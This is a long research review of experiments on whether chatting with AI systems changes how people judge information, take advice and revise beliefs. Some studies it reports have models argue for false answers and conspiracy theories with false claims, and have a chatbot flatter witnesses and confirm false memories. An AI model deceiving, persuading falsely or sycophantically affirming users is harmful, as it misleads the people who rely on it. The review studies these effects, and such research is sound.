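Some researchers compare two chatbots with different conversational styles instead of comparing a chat with a page. In *Chat but Verify* (Liao and Sundar), 477 people used either a more or a less conversational AI assistant that gave them false information. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that participants thought they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each sent it one question chosen from a list. One of the false answers was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. People found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational.

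Participants at least started this exchange themselves, but they used a ready-made question, and the experiment didn't test whether challenging the answer would have helped. It is also hard to make a chatbot more conversational without changing some of its words, so this is a weaker test of presentation alone. Because every answer was false, the result doesn't show whether people became worse at telling true answers from false ones or just more trusting in general.

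The reason for the effect is uncertain too. The published abstract says that the conversational manner weakened the negative machine heuristic, the belief that machines lack human judgement. An earlier conference abstract by Liao and Sundar, apparently about the same experiment, gives social presence as the reason, and both explanations could be true.

The browser-tracking experiment by Yazan and colleagues shows that a chatbot's manner can affect what people do as well as how they rate an answer. In the experiment, 199 participants answered six factual questions with help from a chatbot that was right about three of them. They could question the chatbot, search the web or use other AI tools. Half of them used a neutral chatbot, while the others got the same answers in a warm style that began with "Amazing question!" and included emojis. When the chatbot was wrong, people were more likely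 to choose its answer if it was warm.

So the chance to ask questions did not cancel the effect of friendliness, though this doesn't show that questioning fails when people try it. The difference in manner was also fairly small, since people rated even the neutral chatbot 4.8 out of 7 for warmth and the warm one 5.7. An ordinary web page might feel colder than either chatbot.

### People who click to verify

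Liao and Sundar also tested whether a way to verify the answer would protect people from the false health advice. Chance decided which of four versions each participant got:

- no way to verify the answer
- a small icon warning that the information might be wrong
- a button that people had to click before they could continue, which checked whether evidence supported the answer
- the same kind of button, but optional

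According to McVerry, the icon alone didn't lower credibility, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of the participants verified the answer when they could.

People who choose to click may differ from those who don't, so lower ratings among those who click wouldn't show that clicking made them more sceptical. Suppose half of the participants are sceptics who would rate a false answer 2 out of 5, and the other half are trusting people who would rate it 4. If only the sceptics click an optional button that does nothing, those who click average 2 and those who don't average 4. The button then appears to make people more sceptical, although the average across all participants is 3 with or without it.

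In an experiment by Yazan and colleagues, whether people verified an answer depended mainly on attitudes they already had, such as their general trust in chatbots, and much less on the answer itself. So the people who clicked in the health experiment may have been the ones who already doubted the ginger claim.

A fair test would compare everyone who got a button, including those who ignored it, with everyone who didn't, because chance decided who was in each group. In the example, both groups would average 3, which would show that the button had no effect. The compulsory button is especially useful because even trusting people had to click it. Learning that no evidence supports a claim probably affects some people. But the drop among people who chose to click probably exaggerates how much an optional button would help the average user, and about half of users wouldn't click it.

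### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in what they compared, in what participants could do and in whether the texts contained mistakes.

| Experiment | What varied | Could people type? | Texts | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anderl and colleagues | Page, typed-out chat or voice | No | Accurate and faulty | Harder to tell apart with the voice in both experiments, and in the chat in one |
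| Huschens and colleagues | Images of a chat, an encyclopedia or plain text | No | Accurate | No significant difference |
| Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero | Images of an article, a chat or a forum | No | True and false | False texts more credible in the chat and forum, true ones unchanged |
| Greussing and colleagues | Unfolding chat or static text, from a chatbot or a scientist | No | Accurate | More credible as an unfolding chat |
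| Chen and colleagues | Gradual or instant display in a chat | Yes | Not separated | Gradual display won more votes |
| Liao and Sundar | More or less conversational chatbot | One ready-made question | False | More credible when more conversational |
| Yazan and colleagues | Warm or neutral chatbot | Yes | Right and wrong | More agreement with wrong answers when warm |

Two effects could explain the results of the five experiments that changed only the display. Text may seem better when it appears gradually, whether or not it is true, and a conversational layout may make people less likely to notice errors. Huschens and colleagues used still images of accurate text, so neither effect could appear. The health texts were also still images, but some were false, so only the layout effect could appear, and only the false texts gained credibility. The sunscreen text was accurate but appeared gradually,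 so it could benefit from the gradual display. Anderl and colleagues' chat typed out both accurate and faulty answers, so both effects may have occurred.

This explanation fits the results, but it was proposed after they were known, and with so few experiments, other explanations could fit too. For example, the headings in the static version might account for the sunscreen result. Researchers could test the explanation by showing true and false texts in a chat or on a page, either gradually or all at once, for a total of eight combinations. If the explanation is right, gradual display should make all the texts more credible by about the same amount, while the chat layout should make only the false ones more credible.

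The layout effect would be the more harmful of the two, because gradual display would also make people accept more right answers.

### What watching a chat cannot show

In the four experiments where participants couldn't type, they saw answers to questions someone else had asked. Anderl and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that a real conversation would probably have a stronger effect, because social presence may grow as people get used to a chatbot. If so, their experiments underestimate how much conversation harms people's judgement.

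That argument leaves out the reader's ability to ask questions in a real conversation. Someone who read the advice about wolves in a live chat could ask why making a loud noise would stop a wolf from noticing them. A chatbot that tried to answer would probably have to correct itself, because the contradiction is plain once someone points it out. But most readers would see nothing odd about a wrong death toll for the Titanic, so they would never ask about it. A live chat might therefore make people more trusting in general while also helping them correct the mistakes they notice. An experiment in which people only watch can detect some of the added trust but none of the correction.

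Credibility ratings also don't measure whether people would act on what they read, or whether a chat discourages them from looking things up. In their first experiment, Anderl and colleagues excluded 44 of 600 participants because they had looked up the information online. Excluding them makes sense in a test of presentation, but looking things up is one of the main ways people protect themselves from mistakes. People did so about equally often in all three formats. This is slight evidence that a chat doesn't discourage people from checking, though a difference would be hard to detect with only 44 people.

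Even with these gaps, the results suggest that questioning has to make up for any extra belief the chat format creates before people are better off than if they had read a page. Suppose readers reject 60 out of 100 false claims on a page, but only 50 when the same claims appear in a chat they can't reply to. If being able to ask questions leads chat readers to reject eight more, they still accept two more false claims than people who read the page.

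## Whether questioning an AI adviser leads to better decisions

Two experiments let people question an AI adviser in a live conversation before making a final decision, with conflicting results. In one, people who could ask the AI to explain itself abandoned more of their own correct decisions, while in the other, people who could argue with the AI accepted its wrong advice less often. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted decisions, describes the wider research as similarly split.

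### Asking for explanations

In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, each participant judged ten applications before and after seeing the AI's advice, which was right about seven of them. One group got only the advice, while the others also had a dashboard of explanations, one of two scripted chats, or a GPT-4 assistant that they could ask anything. The second scripted chat also compared the three factors each participant considered most important with the AI's reasoning.

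Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of correct first decisions that people keep when the advice is wrong. It was 0.57 in the group that got only the advice, so people who had correctly judged an applicant a bad risk kept that decision a little more than half the time when the AI recommended the loan. In the group with the LLM assistant, RSR was 0.11, so people kept about one correct decision in nine.

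| What people had besides the advice | Right first decisions kept despite wrong advice | Right first decisions given up | Wrong first decisions corrected after right advice | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 57% | 43% | 35% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 29% | 71% | 50% | 65% |
| Scripted chat | 23% | 77% | 60% | 67% |
| Scripted chat with comparison | 26% | 74% | 52% | 64% |
| LLM assistant | 11% | 89% | 48% | 63% |

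Most of the harm came with the explanations, whether or not people got them in a conversation. With a dashboard of explanations, people kept 29 percent of their right decisions, down from 57 percent without it. The scripted chats were not significantly worse than the dashboard, but the LLM assistant was. He and colleagues added the LLM group later, outside their preregistered plan, so the people in it may have differed from those in the other groups. Each person also faced only three pieces of wrong advice, so individual scores are very rough.

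The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, even though self-reliance fell so far. If someone disagreed with the AI about four applications and the AI was right about three of them, then at the rates in the table they would make about 1.6 right decisions out of four, with either the advice alone or the LLM assistant. With the assistant, they would correct more of their own mistakes but adopt more of the AI's. People spent an average of 62 minutes on the study with the assistant, compared with 22 minutes without any explanations. Someone who followed the AI every time would have scored 70 percent, more than any group did.

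The 61 users of the LLM assistant did ask questions, sending it 1,946 messages, or about three per application. Around 40 percent were questions the researchers had supplied, such as which features mattered most. He and colleagues sort the meaningful messages into requests for explanations, greetings, and requests for an opinion, such as "Do you think the loan application is creditworthy?" Objections are not among the main types. Most people seem to have used the chat to learn more about the AI's view, and if its advice was wrong, asking for its opinion again would probably get them the same wrong advice.

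Some evidence supports He and colleagues' suggestion that an illusion of explanatory depth was to blame. Participants who felt that the explanations had improved their understanding tended to keep fewer of their correct decisions (a correlation of −0.29). In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), people who could discuss an AI's explanations with a chatbot reported larger gains in understanding than those who couldn't, so a chat may strengthen that feeling of understanding.

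But an illusion can't be the full explanation. He and colleagues also measured how closely the factors people chose matched those that drove the AI's predictions. People whose factors matched better were more accurate overall, but they also kept fewer right decisions (−0.30). Even an accurate understanding of why an AI reached its conclusion can make that conclusion more persuasive, because a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction gives reasons for the wrong answer.

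### Arguing factor by factor

Ma and colleagues built an AI adviser that people could argue with. They asked 153 participants to predict whether a US university would admit each of four applicants, first without help. One group then saw the AI's recommendation with an ordinary explanation of how much each factor, such as grades or recommendation letters, had contributed. Before seeing the recommendation, a second group had to say how much each factor raised or lowered the applicant's chance of admission. They then saw the AI's figures next to their own, and a chatbot pointed out large disagreements and invited them to defend their view or question the AI's. A third group had no AI. The researchers chose hard cases, and the AI was right about only two of the four.

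| | Arguing with the AI | Ordinary explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong final decisions after wrong advice | 47% | 65% |
| Wrong final decisions after right advice | 32% | 29% |
| Accuracy | 59.8% | 52.4% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 23% | 51% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.47 | 5.52 |
| Typical time per decision | 236 seconds | 33 seconds |

All of these differences were significant except the one after correct advice. People who argued with the AI therefore trusted it less, which was appropriate because its advice was no more accurate than chance, and they made better decisions. The first row isn't directly comparable with the loan figures because it includes people who were wrong before they saw the advice.

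Ma and colleagues conclude that people who argued with the AI weren't just doubting everything, since they made about as many mistakes after right advice as the other group. But people who mostly ignored the AI could produce much the same result. Those who argued typically moved their estimate of an applicant's chances 8.5 percent of the way towards the AI's, compared with 54 percent for those who got ordinary explanations. They also weren't significantly more accurate than people with no AI. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that arguing protected people from a bad adviser, but weaker evidence that they learned to tell its good advice from its bad.

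People did show some discernment in the conversations. They expressed doubts or asked the AI questions in about a third of them, and corrected themselves in 15 percent. The AI had also learned from its data to add 11 percentage points to an applicant's chances if they were from the US and subtract 4 if they were from Asia. Fifteen of the 48 people who argued with it noticed this bias. One asked why an applicant's country mattered and said the penalty could look racist. This error is like the maze route that goes through a wall, because anyone can see the problem once the AI lists its reasons.

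### How the AI changed its opinion

The adviser could also give way. Its opinion on each factor shifted towards the person's by an amount that depended on how good their argument was and how unsure the AI was:

new opinion = [(1 − U) × A + S × H] ÷ [(1 − U) + S]

Here A is the AI's current opinion, H is the human's, U is the AI's uncertainty and S is the strength of the human's argument. U and S range from 0 to 1.

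Ma and colleagues give an example in which the AI estimates that an applicant's grades add 13 points to the chance of admission and the person estimates that they subtract 5. If the AI's uncertainty is 0.2 and the strength of the person's argument is 0.4, the AI's new estimate is (0.8 × 13 + 0.4 × −5) ÷ 1.2 = +7. If the argument's strength is 0.8, the new estimate is +4. The AI's overall estimate is the sum of its estimates for all the factors, so a shift of 6 or 9 points can turn a narrow acceptance into a rejection.

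The rule sensibly gives a worthless argument (S = 0) no effect and moves a completely certain AI (U = 0) no more than halfway, however good the argument. But a language model, GPT-3.5, rated the arguments on qualities such as clarity, logic and use of evidence, and a clear, well-organised argument can still be wrong. The rule also starts from the AI's current opinion, so repeating the first argument would move that opinion again, from +7 to +3. This comes close to rewarding persistence, which is a mild form of sycophancy.

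Participants disagreed about whether the AI yielded too easily. Eleven of the 48 thought it changed too much, while others thought it didn't compromise enough. Thirteen weren't sure why or how it had changed, and one wondered whether it had responded to the argument or was just programmed to agree.

### Why the two experiments disagree

In both experiments people decided before they saw any advice, so deciding first can't explain the difference. How thoroughly they committed themselves might still matter. Everyone in the loan experiment named three important factors, whereas the people who argued about admissions had put a number on every factor. Someone who has worked out a detailed position may be harder to talk out of it, whether or not it is right.

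The accuracy of the advice probably explains part of the difference. An AI that is right half the time is no use to anyone who follows it blindly, so people lose little by sticking to their own judgment. They lose more by doing so as the AI improves. The next table uses the error rates from the admissions experiment (47 and 32 percent with arguing, 65 and 29 percent with ordinary explanations), assuming they would stay the same with a better AI.

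| The AI is right | Accuracy with arguing | Accuracy with ordinary explanations | Accuracy of always following the AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% of the time | 60.5% | 53.0% | 50% |
| 70% of the time | 63.5% | 60.2% | 70% |
| 90% of the time | 66.5% | 67.4% | 90% |

If the AI were right 70 percent of the time, as it was in the loan experiment, the benefit of arguing would fall by more than half, and at about 86 percent it would disappear. The 86 percent figure is unreliable because it depends on a small difference that may be due to chance, and because people would probably do better on easier cases. Still, an arguing chatbot that helps people with an unreliable adviser could easily waste their time with a good one. The AI's accuracy can't fully explain why the two experiments' results differ, though, because the rates at which people followed wrong advice also differ, and those rates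 count only cases where the AI was wrong.

Showing people where they disagree with the AI seems less important. The second scripted loan chat showed people how their reasons compared with the AI's, and they kept 26 percent of their correct decisions, about the same as with the ordinary scripted chat. But they couldn't reply to the AI, so perhaps seeing a disagreement helps only if people can then discuss it.

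A chatbot can answer every question correctly without correcting a user's misunderstanding. The first chatbot in *Explanation Navigator* (2026), for example, gave people relevant explanations of an AI's decision but did not tell them when a conclusion they had already drawn was unsupported. People who state their view and defend it, rather than only asking for explanations, give the AI a chance to correct them and may notice a weakness in their reasoning as they write it down.

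Another possibility is that people held firm because the admissions AI argued badly. Its chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, and the researchers restricted it to statistics from a simple prediction model. Fifteen participants complained that it relied too heavily on data over logic, and one said it "did not give me convincing justifications". If so, a current model might win many more of the same arguments.

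### An adviser that is good at arguing

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested a much more persuasive adviser. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5 for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to say false things. They told participants that the study involved some deception and that the adviser might not always be correct, but did not tell them that it was instructed to argue for a particular answer.

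In the third experiment, some of the 420 participants got a one-line message stating the adviser's answer instead of a conversation. On the last question, every participant started out very sure of the right answer, and the adviser argued for the wrong one. After a conversation, 42 percent gave up their answer, compared with 17 percent after the one-line message. So being able to argue doesn't in itself protect people, at least from a model that is trying to persuade them.

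However, conversation also corrected many more mistakes than a one-line message did. On the first four questions, among people who never learned the right answers, conversation persuaded 81 percent of those who disagreed with the adviser when it was right and 48 percent when it was wrong. The one-line message persuaded 25 percent when the adviser was right and 32 percent when it was wrong. If the adviser were right in half of 200 disagreements, people would end up with 133 right answers after a conversation and 93 after a one-line message. Jones and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison. The one-line message also gave no reasons, so a written argument might have worked as well as the chat.

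People were much worse at judging the adviser than at judging its individual arguments, and talking to it did not teach them whether to trust it. After four conversations in which it had been wrong every time, 48 percent still let it talk them out of the right answer to the last question, compared with 38 percent of those whose adviser had always been right. That difference could easily be chance. Feedback did teach people which adviser to trust. When they learned the right answer after each conversation, the figures were 21 percent for the adviser that had always been wrong and 67 percent for the one that had always been right.

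In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and everyone got feedback. On the last question, people adopted the AI's answer 78 percent of the time when it was right and 63 percent when it was wrong. With a human adviser, the figures were 65 and 33 percent. Human advisers were less persuasive, but people seemed better at telling when a human adviser was wrong. This fits the idea that people evolved to argue with each other, although the gap between how often people adopted right and wrong answers wasn't significantly larger with human advisers than with the AI.

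How much people already knew also mattered. Jones and colleagues combined the four experiments and found that when people were 50 percent confident in their own answers, the AI was about equally persuasive whether it was right or wrong. When people were 90 percent confident, the AI was about 17 percentage points more persuasive when it was right. Arguing with a chatbot may therefore help people defend what they already know but help little with unfamiliar subjects, such as an illness they have never heard of.

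These experiments make it more plausible that the admissions adviser helped because it could concede. GPT-4.5 sometimes conceded despite its instructions. Across the whole project, the models conceded in 8 percent of conversations where they were defending a wrong answer, but in only one of 1,467 where they were defending a right one. After a concession, people who had disagreed with the AI almost always kept their own answer. An adviser that concedes mainly when it is wrong gives people useful information, but one that concedes whenever someone argues well, as under the admissions formula, may only be repeating their own opinion to them.

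### Other recent experiments

Later studies are at best partial replications. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, gave 42 people predictions of hourly bicycle rentals from a model with deliberate flaws, such as predicting more rentals in high winds. During practice, half could ask an LLM assistant about the model and half could read written questions and answers. They then made new predictions without help. The chat group's predictions were off by an average of 101 bicycles and the reading group's by 98, both better than the model's 121. The groups were also about equally good at identifying where the model went wrong, scoring 34 and 31 percent.

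None of the differences between the two groups was significant. Kruschel and colleagues don't expect a much larger sample to change this, but with only 42 people they could have missed a moderate effect. Participants also didn't use either kind of help much. The result fits the small difference between the dashboard and the scripted chats in the loan experiment. The study didn't test arguing, because the assistant's job was to explain the model.

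*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports a more mixed result with an older model, GPT-3.5. The study did not show that people who interacted with the model were more accurate than the model alone, but they moved less towards its guess when the guess was wrong.

### How to find out what helps

To separate the possible explanations, researchers could give every participant the same task, have them rate each factor before seeing the AI's advice, and then randomly assign them to one of five versions:

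1. The AI's advice with a written explanation.
2. The same, with the main disagreements marked.
3. The same, with a chatbot that answers questions about the explanation.
4. The same, but the chatbot also responds to objections and never changes its recommendation.
5. The same, but the recommendation can change in response to a good argument.

Each version adds one feature to the one before it. If visible conflict helps, people should keep more of their right decisions in version 2 than in version 1. If arguing helps, the improvement should come in version 4. If arguing helps only when the adviser can concede, the improvement should not come until version 5. A sixth version, in which the AI concedes at random, would show whether people benefit from learning that its case is weak or just from hearing it agree with them. Researchers would also have to count how often people correct their own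 mistakes, because a version that only makes people stubborn would otherwise look like a success.

Half of the participants should get an AI that is right 50 percent of the time and the other half one that is right 90 percent of the time. Testing the more accurate AI would be expensive because it makes few mistakes and each person can judge only a few cases. When Ma and colleagues tried eight or ten cases in a pilot study, people took more than an hour and stopped discussing the disagreements after three or four. With four cases each, 250 people would produce only about 100 responses to wrong advice from this AI, so testing it in all five main versions would take 1,250 people. Kruschel and colleagues plan a larger study, with a more realistic error rate, that compares no help, written answers and a chat. It should show more clearly whether explanations work better in a chat than on a page,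 but not whether people gain anything from arguing.

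## Whether a two-way exchange changes beliefs more than a written message

The one-line message in the experiments by Jones and colleagues contained no reasons for its answer. Other researchers have compared conversations with written texts that argue a case or list relevant facts. Most of them measured how far people moved towards the AI's position, but moving towards it makes people's beliefs more accurate only if that position is right.

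### Political opinions

The largest comparison is in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues asked UK adults to rate their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, before and after an AI tried to persuade them. Most participants talked with the AI, for seven turns and nine minutes on average, while some only read a 200-word argument it had written.

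Conversations with GPT-4o shifted people's opinions by 2.94 points more than its written messages did, or 41 percent more. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points, or 52 percent. These figures imply that the messages shifted opinions by about 7 points and the conversations by about 10. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

The conversations probably also contained much more text than the written argument. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) had chatbots argue with people about US policies, also for about seven turns. The chatbot typically wrote 614 words and the person 68. If the UK conversations were similar, people in them read about three times as much as those who got the written argument, and a longer written argument might have closed some of the gap.

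Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues think that much of the AI's persuasiveness comes from information density, the number of checkable claims it makes in a conversation. They randomly gave the models one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories or to appeal to the person's moral values. The instruction to provide facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models were only told to be as persuasive as possible. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim was associated with a further 0.30-point shift in opinion.

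At that rate, a conversation would need 10 to 12 more claims than the written argument to explain its whole advantage, but the average conversation contained only 5.6 claims. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 may have made more, and the rate might be different for written text. Still, extra claims probably explain only part of the advantage. The rest could come from the AI responding to what people said.

Chen, Kalla and Le gave newer models the same instruction to use facts and found that it didn't make them more persuasive overall. In their first experiment, it reduced GPT-4.1's effect on people's support for a policy from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points, while the other three models were slightly more persuasive with it. An instruction can change more about a reply than the number of facts in it, so this result doesn't rule out that facts persuade.

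Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for conversation. They had GPT-4 try to change the minds of about 3,700 Americans on immigration or on teachers' political views in the classroom. It used one of four methods:

- a generic message
- a message tailored to the person
- a six-turn argument
- a six-turn "motivational interview", which encourages people to find their own reasons to change

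Both kinds of conversation and both kinds of message shifted opinions by about 2.5 to 4 points. The researchers had predicted that each kind of conversation would shift opinions more than either kind of message, and their experiments were large enough to detect differences of 2 points or more.

These results conflict less than they seem to. If a written message moves people by 2.5 points, a 41 percent advantage is only about 1 point, which Argyle and colleagues would probably have missed. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) also found no significant difference between single messages and interactive exchanges, but it had only eight results for messages and four for exchanges. Conversation is probably somewhat more persuasive than a short written argument about politics, but the difference is hard to detect when the AI isn't very persuasive.

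### Conspiracy theories

Many political questions have no right answer. Most conspiracy theories are false, so someone who stops believing one has usually corrected a mistake.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand introduced the usual method for studying this in 2024. Participants describe a conspiracy theory they find convincing and explain why. An AI condenses the theory into one sentence, and participants rate their confidence that the sentence is true from 0 to 100. They then talk for three rounds with a model instructed to talk them out of the theory, and rate the sentence again. In the original experiments, belief fell considerably and the effect was still there two months later.

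In these conversations the AI corrects a person's mistake, whereas someone who asks a chatbot a question may have to catch the chatbot's mistake. The method can show whether conversation makes good evidence more persuasive, but not whether people would notice bad evidence.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) used a version of this method just after two shootings, the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the political activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Participants who held a conspiracy theory about the event either discussed it with an AI, read a list of the known facts, or talked to the AI about something unrelated.

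The conversation reduced belief by 5.60 points more than the list did after the Trump shooting, and by 6.48 points more after the Kirk shooting. Compared with the unrelated chat, the list reduced belief by only about 1 point each time. Results on other measures were weaker, and the conversation did not in either experiment raise trust in the official explanation significantly more than the list did.

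The AI did surprisingly well given how little was known about the man who shot at Trump. It relied less on evidence than it does with older conspiracy theories, and more on urging people to be cautious while the facts were unclear. It could also point out that missing information isn't evidence of a plot. A bare list of facts can't do either, so if it gives no motive for the shooting, readers can take that as a sign of a cover-up. The experiments therefore compare a conversation that makes an argument to a text that doesn't, and a written argument might have done much better than the list.

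### One message instead of a conversation

*Just the Facts* gets closer to testing the two-way exchange. In the first of its two experiments, 1,290 participants talked to GPT-4, and Costello and colleagues changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
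| AI told to be brief | 13.8 |
| Participants told it was a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version differed clearly from the standard one, which gives good reason to think that evidence and reasoning matter. The other features could still make a smaller difference, because the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, more than half of the standard effect. The instruction to avoid evidence also had other effects, as the AI told more stories and appealed more to empathy.

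The second experiment, with 903 participants and GPT-5.2, tested whether changing people's beliefs requires a conversation. Belief fell by 14.6 points among those who had the standard conversation and by 11.8 points among those who read a single message from the AI. It fell by only 1.4 points in a control group that chatted about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. Among people who initially thought their theory was more likely true than false, 23 percent thought it more likely false after the conversation, compared with 17 percent after the single message.

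Costello and colleagues estimate from this that the message accounted for 79 percent of the effect, after adjusting for people's initial beliefs. The plausible range is 58 to 101 percent, so the later rounds may have contributed anywhere from nothing to about two-fifths of the total effect.

The conversation's advantage is slightly less certain because more people dropped out of that group. About 5 percent left before giving a final rating, compared with 1 percent in the message group. If those who left were mostly people the AI had failed to persuade, their absence would make the conversation look more effective than it was. When the researchers counted everyone who left as unpersuaded, the conversation's effect was 12.5 points and the message's was 10.3, or 82 percent as large.

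The "single message" was the first reply in a conversation, since participants had already told the AI what they believed and why, and it responded to those reasons. An ordinary web page can't do that, so the experiment is weak evidence that interaction hardly matters. It is better evidence that the first relevant reply produces most of the change in belief, and that further rounds add a modest amount at most. Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer may not need a long argument with it, as long as they say what bothers them and the reply is accurate.

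The following table shows these results alongside the earlier ones, giving the approximate effect of each text and conversation compared with people whom nobody tried to persuade.

| Written text | Effect of the text (points) | Effect of a conversation (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| List of facts about the Trump shooting | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| List of facts about the Kirk shooting | 1.0 | 7.5 |
| 200-word political argument by GPT-4o | 7.2 | 10.1 |
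| 200-word political argument by GPT-4.5 | 6.9 | 10.5 |
| Message responding to the person's own reasons | 10.3 | 13.1 |

A conversation had at least five times the effect of a list of facts, about one and a half times the effect of a written argument, and about 1.3 times the effect of a tailored message. So conversation seems to have a smaller advantage when the written text argues a case and addresses the reader's reasons. But the topics and models also differ between the rows, so this pattern is only suggestive.

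### When the AI argues for something false

An AI that can talk people out of false beliefs may also be able to talk them into others. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

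In the second of their four experiments, which used the ordinary version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against it. The difference in size between these changes could easily be due to chance. About 23 percent of the AI's main factual claims were false when it argued for a theory, compared with 4.5 percent when it argued against one, yet participants thought its arguments for the theory were stronger. One person went from 49 to 99 percent sure that the government sprays chemicals from planes to control people's behaviour after the AI argued for this.

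The truth did have some advantages:

- In the first experiment, 16 percent of people moved by 40 points or more when the AI argued against a theory, compared with 7 percent when it argued for one.
- People who had heard the AI argue for a theory then had a second conversation in which it corrected its false claims. On average, they ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. The person who was 99 percent sure about the chemicals dropped to 10 percent.
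- In the third experiment, the researchers told the AI to use only accurate arguments. It still reduced belief by 11.0 points when arguing against a theory, but it raised belief by only 4.6 when arguing for one.

The last result arose partly because the AI sometimes refused to argue for the theory or argued against it, but its arguments were also less persuasive when it followed its instructions. Newer models differed widely in the fourth experiment. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when told to argue for a theory, but GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. Whether people ended up closer to the truth therefore depended more on what the model said than on their own ability to spot falsehoods.

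Everyone in these experiments could object to what the AI said, but this evidently didn't protect them much. The experiments were a harder test than everyday use because the AI was instructed to mislead people who had no firm opinion, whereas a chatbot that gets a date wrong has no instructions to defend the mistake. The experiments also didn't include a written version of the arguments, so they don't show whether a page of the same false claims would have misled people less.

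### Correcting a belief without teaching a skill

Conversation could also protect people by teaching them to recognise falsehoods on their own. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 67 people in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, people judged whether four news pictures and their headlines were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot and judged them again. They then judged new items without help.

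The chatbot raised people's accuracy on the items they discussed with it by about 21 percentage points. But their accuracy on new items was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, mainly because they missed more of the fakes.

The experiment doesn't show that the chatbot made people worse at spotting fakes, because no group did the sessions without AI and boredom or tiredness could explain the decline. Accuracy at the start of each session, before people used the chatbot, fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, which could be chance. The experiment is better evidence that people learned nothing lasting, but a written fact-check might have taught them just as little.

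The researchers had also removed the items that the chatbot got wrong in testing. Participants changed their minds in 81 percent of the conversations they started with a wrong answer, and kept their answer in 99 percent of those they started with a right one. Someone who agreed with the chatbot every time would have done even better, so these results don't necessarily reflect good judgement. If people learn from such conversations, they may mostly learn that the chatbot is reliable.

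The kind of conversation may matter. People tended to be better at recognising fakes on their own if the chatbot had asked them guiding questions, and worse if it had given them the answer at the start. This fits Sarkar's proposal that AI should prompt people to think critically. But the finding is only a correlation, and the chatbot may have asked more questions of people who were already doing well.

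### False memories of a robbery

A user may also bring the mistake to the conversation. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews* by Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), 200 people watched a silent video of an armed robbery. Most then answered 25 questions about it, five of which contained false details. One question mentioned where the robbers' car dropped them off, although they had arrived on foot. People answered in a written survey, to a chatbot that only read out the same questions, or to an LLM-based chatbot that also responded to what they said. A control group skipped this stage.

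The researchers then tested everyone's memory of the five details, and tested it again a week later.

| How people answered the misleading questions | False memories straight away | False memories a week later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not at all | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| LLM chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The scripted chatbot was not significantly worse than the survey, so there is little sign that the chat format alone did harm. The LLM chatbot was significantly worse than both in the first test, but Chan and colleagues had instructed it to agree with people's answers and reinforce them. If someone said they remembered a security camera near the car, it told them they were right, added that the camera had probably filmed the vehicle, and praised their attention to detail.

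The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about the effect of false confirmation than about that of conversation. A survey that displayed the same praise after each answer might have created just as many false memories. But a survey would have to be designed to confirm wrong answers, whereas a sycophantic chatbot may confirm a false memory whenever a user mentions one. Users who ask a chatbot to check a mistaken belief could then become more convinced of it.

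### Good answers or worn-down resistance

Further rounds of conversation might persuade people more than a single message for two main reasons. The AI may answer objections that the message left open, or people may get tired of arguing with something that always has a reply and give in. If the first explanation is right, being able to question an AI is useful, at least when its answers are accurate. If the second is right, a long argument with a mistaken chatbot is risky even for someone with good objections.

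The evidence leans towards the first explanation. In *Just the Facts*, a single message had most of the effect of a conversation, and one message has little chance to wear anyone down. Conversations also worked at least as well when the AI's replies were half as long. When the AI gave no evidence or reasoning, it persuaded people much less over the same three rounds. However, the experiments measured belief only before and after the whole conversation, so they don't show what happens in the later rounds.

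The effects of the conspiracy conversations lasted for months, whereas someone who gave in just to end an argument might be expected to return to their old view. But this is only limited evidence that good reasons changed people's minds, because the false memories of the robbery also lasted a week, and nobody had given people good reasons for those. Equal persuasion for true and false theories doesn't show this either, because an invented fact can answer an objection just as convincingly as a real one if the listener can't check it.

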